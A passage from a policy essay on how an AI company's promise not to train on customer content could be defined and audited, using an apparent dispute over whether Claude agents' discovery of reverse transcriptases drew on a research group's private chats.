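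To check it, an auditor would need a complete list of the runs and their datasets, plus the group's accounts and unpublished drafts. Anthropic may keep chats for training in de-identified form, so she would have to search for the group's text as well as its accounts. The nickname "jumbotrons" could help her find the text, but jumbotrons are also giant screens in sports stadiums, so she would look for the word close to "phage" (a virus that infects bacteria) or "transcriptase" (the type of enzyme). She would then have to search for descriptions of the repeats that don't use the nickname.

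A match that she could trace to the group's accounts would disprove the denial, but it would not prove that Claude had relied on the group's work to find ART. The technical report on the discovery, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.), attributes the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. That suggests the model could have noticed the pattern without a hint, although a hint might still have influenced where it looked.

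The denial about access could become:

"From the day our molecular biology team formed until we announced ART, nobody on the team could open customers' content. Nobody outside the team who wrote the agents' instructions or chose their data and tools could open it, and neither could the agents."

The evidence would be a list of the people involved, their permission history, the access logs, and a list of the tools and data sources the agents could reach. The auditor should also get the transcripts of the agents' sessions, which Yoon and colleagues cite to show how Claude found the repeats. The sessions contain 215.6 million tokens, too many to read, but software could search them in minutes. If nothing resembling the group's work entered an agent's input before it flagged the repeats, the agent probably did not find them by retrieving that work.

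Neither denial addresses Mestre's later view that people guided the search. Anthropic's announcement says its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", but that phase began after the agents had filed their reports, so it can't explain how they found the repeats. An investigator would want to know how the team arrived at the brief, because if the scientists had tried five briefs and kept the one that gave the best results, the final search would still have run without human input. Earlier versions of the brief, records of trial runs and interviews about what the scientists already knew would help to show how the brief was developed.

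### Objections

Security teams need to scan traffic, keep suspicious text and learn from unexpected attacks, and they could object that these definitions forbid such ordinary work. The commitment lists scanning as a permitted use, so it allows the monitoring that Anthropic says it needs to detect stolen credentials. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, suggest that a company can also look for patterns across requests without storing the text itself.

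But a closed list will sometimes be out of date, and engineers facing a new kind of attack shouldn't have to wait for lawyers to amend a contract. The commitment could let the company use content for an unlisted security purpose for up to 14 days, if it tells the auditor within one day and customers afterwards. The company would still need permission to train on harmless text. Security teams would have less data than they would like, and a company that considers this restriction too dangerous could openly ask for a wider exception.

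Lawyers may worry that precise definitions invite loopholes. If "train" means changing weights, a company could still store customers' best ideas in a library that its chatbot consults before every answer. The promise about use would prohibit this, because it bans every use that isn't on its list. The safest structure is a broad prohibition with narrow, precise exceptions. Vague words are most dangerous in the exceptions. Venable notes that permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a service can authorise training, so a customer who accepts one of those verbs may have agreed to much more than she realised.

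Even a precise exception can leave a loophole. If the rule on statistics exempted any table based on 1,000 customers, a company could list the research topics of 1,000 laboratories one by one. Requiring every figure to combine data from 1,000 customers closes that loophole, but others will remain. The contract should therefore say that if a term has two reasonable meanings, the one that protects the customer more applies. This gives the company a reason to find ambiguities before its customers do.

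Companies can reasonably say that some of the evidence is a trade secret. A list of training runs would show competitors what a company is working on, and a list of what its software scans for could help attackers. But publishing a definition, such as one saying that "train" includes safety classifiers, would reveal almost nothing. The company can publish its definitions and exceptions, show the records only to the auditor, and let her publish whether it kept each promise.

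Companies already disclose sensitive work selectively. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which distillers can also read, Anthropic outlined new methods for protecting Claude and estimated that they had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

Besides naming the auditor, the commitment should specify which records she can see, when her report is due, and that the company can't veto her verdict. It should also require her to report any records the company withheld. If the company misses the deadline, the auditor should tell customers, because a promised audit that never appears is easy to overlook.

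The last objection is that consumers won't read any of this. Most won't, so the company should put a short summary next to the training setting:

"We don't train AI on your chats, except that if a reviewer confirms that a chat breaks our rules, we may use it to train filters that detect misuse. Software scans every chat. People can read a chat only if software flags it, you ask for help or the law requires it. We delete chats within 30 days after you delete them, unless a court orders us to keep them or a reviewer confirms misuse."

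The detailed definitions would go in a technical annex, and the contract would make both the annex and the summary binding. The annex could explain the summary but could not add exceptions to it. If the two conflicted, whichever protected the customer more would apply. A few careful readers, such as journalists and employers' lawyers, could check the annex on everyone's behalf.

The company would have to announce changes 30 days ahead and show the old and new wording side by side. New terms would apply only to content it received afterwards. If someone resumed an old conversation, their earlier messages would stay under the old terms.

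For people who won't read even four sentences, the default setting matters more than any definition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mestre decided to stop using Claude despite Anthropic's denial. A scientist who has never heard of the dispute won't make that choice or look for the setting, but she is still protected if training is off until she turns it on.
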